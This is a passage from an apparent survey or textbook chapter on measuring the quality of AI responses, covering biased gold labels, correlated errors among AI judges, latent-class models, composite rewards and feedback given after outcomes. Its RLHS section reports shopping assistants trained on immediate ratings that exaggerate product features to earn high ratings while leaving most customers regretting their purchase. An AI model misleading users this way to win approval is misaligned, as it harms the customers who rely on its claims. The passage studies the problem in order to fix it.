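Narrower questions produce more agreement. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), annotators judged whether AI-written reports contained specific pieces of knowledge. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), experts compared whole reports, and a similar measure of agreement was 0.43, with 0.50 for law and 0.35 for the arts. A developer could define V as the number of required facts a report contains, but a report can contain them all and still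 be badly argued.

Advice fails the test for a different reason. Suppose a model advises someone to leave her job, and a year later she is happier. She might have been just as happy if she had stayed, and no amount of money or time would let us find out. A randomised experiment can measure the average effect of advice on many people, but not V for any single response.

### Noise, shared bias and undefined goals

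Gold labels can go wrong in three ways, each with a different remedy.

| Problem | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | An expert sometimes misreads a report | Ask more experts |
| Shared bias | The experts and the AI judge both overrate long reports | Measure quality in a different way |
| Undefined goal | Some experts value originality and others thoroughness | Decide what a good report is |

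*Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* describes a case of shared bias in dentistry. Researchers test AI systems that look for disease around tooth roots on X-rays, and the reference labels often come from experts who looked at the same X-rays. If the disease doesn't show on the image, both the system and the experts will miss it. The labels are therefore adequate for testing whether a system finds what an X-ray shows, but not whether it finds the disease.

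Psychologists say a measure has construct validity if it reflects the concept it is meant to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces the idea to a 1955 paper by Cronbach and Meehl. A measure can give consistent results and still lack construct validity, as word count does when used to measure essay quality.

Sometimes several ratings are reasonable because the instructions are ambiguous or people disagree on principle. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) found that an AI judge can look best under one way of collecting human ratings and be among the worst under another. Asking more people the same question wouldn't settle which judge to use.

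### Correcting towards a biased gold label

Write the gold label as G = V + g, where g is its own error. The correction from the previous section then gives, on average,

average S − average (S − G) = average G = average V + average g

If g averages zero, the corrected estimate is still right on average, but the developer needs more labels to reach the same precision. If experts overrate the responses by two points, the corrected estimate is also two points too high, no matter how many labels the developer collects or how much weight the stand-in gets.

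Take the earlier example where answer A deserves 8 points, the longer answer B deserves 4, and the stand-in adds 5 points to long answers. The result depends on how much the experts also favour length:

| Experts' bonus for long answers | Error found in B's score | B's corrected score | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 9 | −1 |

In the last row, validation finds no error, but training would still favour the worse answer. Correcting the stand-in can even do harm. If it had scored both answers accurately, correcting it towards experts who add 5 points for length would have put B ahead.

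If experts overrate two policies by the same amount, their gold labels still rank the policies correctly. But training can make the responses that experts overrate more common, so the error may be larger for one policy than for the other.

### What two imperfect measures can reveal

Without a trusted label, a developer can compare two imperfect measures of the same responses, such as scores from a human rater and an AI judge. Suppose both use the same scale and their errors are unrelated to V:

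M₁ = V + e₁ and M₂ = V + e₂

Cov(M₁, M₂) = Var(V) + Cov(e₁, e₂)

If the errors are also unrelated to each other, the last term is zero and the covariance equals the variance of V. Dividing it by the variance of M₁ gives the reliability of M₁, the share of its variance that reflects real differences in quality. If V and each error have a variance of 1, each measure has a variance of 2 and a reliability of 0.5.

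The second measure can also correct a regression. In the earlier subscription example, each point of quality adds ten days to a subscription. With a reliability of 0.5, regressing subscription length on M₁ gives only five. The developer can instead use M₂ as an instrument, a variable that is related to V but not to the error in M₁:

estimated effect = Cov(y, M₂) / Cov(M₁, M₂) = 10 × Var(V) / Var(V) = 10

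Here y is the length of the subscription, and the error in M₂ must also be unrelated to everything else that affects it.

Both methods fail if the measures share errors. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the covariance of the measures is 1.5, so the estimated reliability is 0.75 instead of 0.5. The instrument gives 10 / 1.5 = 6.7 days instead of ten. In the earlier example, where the best of 100 responses scored 3.55, the developer would expect that response to have a quality of 2.66, but the true average is 1.77.

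The developer can't detect this mistake from the two measures alone. A third measure with unrelated errors could expose it, because its covariance with either of the others would be 1 instead of 1.5. The developer would need a reason to believe that the third measure's errors are unrelated. For example, it might record what users did instead of what a judge thought of the text.

Comparing two measures can reveal a difference in their biases, but not a bias they share. If an AI judge adds 0.3 points per hundred words and human raters add 0.2, regressing the difference between their scores on length gives a slope of 0.1, because the 0.2 points they share cancel out.

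Disagreement between raters can also be hard to interpret. When experts compared whole research reports, two experts chose the same report 71.4% of the time. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* treats this as a practical upper limit on the accuracy of a model trained on their choices. That is correct if the experts choose at random on 57% of pairs and always agree on the rest. But if each expert independently makes the right choice 83% of the time on every pair, a perfect model would match the majority of three experts 92% of the time. Agreement rates alone can't distinguish the two cases, because in both, two experts agree on about 71% of pairs and all three agree on about 57%.

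### How far AI judges share errors

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether the first sentence in a pair implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The gold label was the majority choice of 100 people, so one person's mistake had little effect on it.

The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent judges that would give equally precise averages:

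effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

The nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and at this correlation, adding more judges could never raise that number above 2.6. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges would almost never be unanimously wrong. Differences in how much people disagreed about each item explained only about 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

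Stronger judges may share even more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared judges on pairs of responses from RewardBench 2. Ten judges, made from five small open-weight models with two prompts each, had an average error correlation of 0.21. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time on average, but their average error correlation was 0.56, which made the three equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges.

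Some of that correlation could come from wrong reference labels, since every judge that answers correctly then appears to make the same error. If 5% of the labels were wrong and the three judges' own errors were independent, the measured correlation would still be 0.56. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels at random barely changed their estimate, but that result is for the ten weaker judges, which make many more mistakes themselves. So it isn't clear how much of the 0.56 comes from shared errors and how much from bad labels.

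The correlation between a strong judge's errors and a weak one's was 0.07. Combining six strong judges with five weak ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the combined panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong judges alone. A varied panel doesn't help if its extra members are too inaccurate.

### Latent-class models

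Researchers can sometimes estimate error rates from the judges' verdicts, without gold labels. A latent-class model treats each answer as belonging to an unobserved class, correct or wrong, and finds the error rates that best explain the pattern of verdicts. Dawid and Skene developed a well-known version in 1979.

Three pass-or-fail judges can produce eight patterns of verdicts. The frequencies of these patterns add up to one, so seven are independent. There are also seven unknowns: the share of correct answers, and each judge's false positive and false negative rates. The equations have a solution if the judges' errors are independent among correct answers and among wrong ones. The developer must also assume that the judges are better than chance, because swapping "correct" and "wrong" would otherwise explain the verdicts equally well.

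When judges share errors, the assumption that they err independently fails. In Kohli's tests, Dawid and Skene's method and votes weighted by accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

Some developers instead ask one judge the same question several times. Zhang and Martinez (2026) tested this with seven open-weight models in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*. Each model judged whether 250 answers agreed with a reference answer, repeating each judgement ten times under each of three prompts, for 52,500 judgements in total. Human labels were available for comparison.

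The repeated judgements were so similar that, on the easier of two sets of questions, ten gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Ordinary latent-class models treat such consistency as evidence of accuracy, so they underestimated the total error rate in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and question set. Their 95% intervals for the false positive rate never contained the value computed from human labels.

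Zhang and Martinez give each answer its own probability of passing, drawn from a beta distribution whose average depends on whether the answer is correct. This beta-binomial model has one extra parameter, the correlation between judgements of the same answer, and needs at least five judgements per answer. On the easier questions, its 95% intervals for the false positive rate contained the true value 90% of the time. But the intervals were 53 percentage points wide on average, so they often gave little information about the judge's accuracy.

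The correction also works less well as the correlation rises. In simulations with a correlation of 0.9 and a true total error rate of 25%, the new model still underestimated that rate by about 19 percentage points.

#### How many human labels the model still needs

How accurately the model can estimate the share of correct answers without human labels depends mostly on 1 − f − m, the difference between the pass rates of correct and wrong answers. When this difference exceeded 0.8, the estimate was off by 2.7 points on average. When it was below 0.2, the average error was 33.5 points. A developer needs some human labels to find out which case applies.

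Adding human labels for 10% of the answers cut the average error from 12.2 to 2.7 points for judges that passed correct answers more often than wrong ones. For some weak judges, labels for five to seven answers cut the average error from 28.6 to 3.0 points. That result is too good to expect in practice, because Zhang and Martinez chose the labelled answers so that the share of correct ones was nearly the same as in the whole set. An estimate from seven randomly chosen labels alone would have a standard error of about 19 points.

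Human labels did not help the model identify which of the remaining answers were correct. This limits the model's use in training, which requires a score for each response. Zhang and Martinez recommend the corrections in the previous section for estimating an overall success rate if a random sample of gold labels is available, because those corrections rely on weaker assumptions.

### Adding several scores together

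Developers often combine scores for accuracy, clarity, safety and other qualities into one reward. Economists similarly combine several indicators into an index of health or wealth. *On the (Mis)Use of Composite Indices* (Millimet and Paloyo, 2026) distinguishes two reasons for doing so.

Indicators are reflective if they are all effects of the thing being measured. For instance, a person's financial literacy affects their answers to many survey questions, so each answer is a noisy sign of it. Indicators are formative if they make up the thing being measured, as a household's assets make up its wealth. Dropping one of twenty survey questions makes the measure of financial literacy slightly noisier, but omitting the value of a household's home changes what counts as wealth.

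Scores from three judges of accuracy are reflective, meaning they all measure the same thing, so averaging them reduces any noise they don't share. Scores for accuracy, clarity and safety are formative, meaning they combine to make up the goal, V. The weights on them are part of V's definition, which is incomplete until the developer decides how much clarity is worth compared with accuracy.

Millimet and Paloyo prove that no weighted sum of indicators can guarantee correct estimates of every coefficient in a regression that uses it as an explanatory variable. In their applications, which include US election data from 2024, conclusions often depended on how they built the index. The proof doesn't cover training, where the index is the target, but the choice of index matters there too. Suppose answer A scores 8 for accuracy and 5 for clarity, while answer B scores 6 and 8:

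| How the developer combines the scores | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Adds them | 13 | 14 |
| Counts accuracy twice | 21 | 20 |
| Divides each by its standard deviation (1 for accuracy, 3 for clarity), then adds | 9.7 | 8.7 |

Dividing by the standard deviation is not neutral, because it makes one point of accuracy count as much as three points of clarity. If training makes the clarity scores more alike and their standard deviation falls to 1, recalculating the index with the same formula puts B ahead again, so the reward favours a different answer.

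### Feedback after the consequences are known

A person who rates advice immediately has to guess how it will turn out, and the advice itself can influence that guess. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether feedback given after the outcome works better. They trained shopping assistants that could see product features the customer could not, and used a language model to rate them. One assistant learned from ratings given right after the conversation, and the other from ratings given after the model saw a simulated outcome, such as whether the television the customer bought had the required resolution.

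In a later test of the assistants, 200 people rated the service from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. True utility was −1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for no purchase and up to 1 for a suitable one, depending on its price.

| Assistant trained on | Rating before outcome | Rating after outcome | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
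| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The two assistants received nearly the same immediate ratings. Simulated outcomes helped because the simulator didn't use the assistant's claims, so exaggerating a product's features couldn't improve the outcome. The simulator could still be wrong. If it overrated one brand, for example, the assistant could learn to recommend that brand.

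Shopping is an easy case because the customer soon learns whether the product is suitable. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,302 people in the UK to talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes about either their hobbies or a personal problem involving health, careers or relationships. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, but that group's well-being was no better than the hobby group's.

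People who followed the advice rated its benefit about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who didn't. The difference was just as large in the hobby group, so it may reflect the kind of person who follows advice or reports doing so. Developers who wait for the outcome still need a comparison group, because without one they might conclude from ratings like these that the advice worked.

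While waiting for labels, the developer may also train a new model, so the labels describe an older policy when they arrive. Some outcomes never appear, such as those of code changes that reviewers block. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that stays silent and so can't learn whether the user needed help. Trying different actions at random can supply these missing outcomes where mistakes do little harm.

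*Situated Memory for Future Agent Decisions* (2026) simulated such random trials for refund decisions, with only about half of the outcomes arriving in time. This feedback reduced losses by 38.5%, or 1.08 points per simulated case, when the system's initial estimates were badly out of date, but increased losses by 0.03 points when the estimates were already right.
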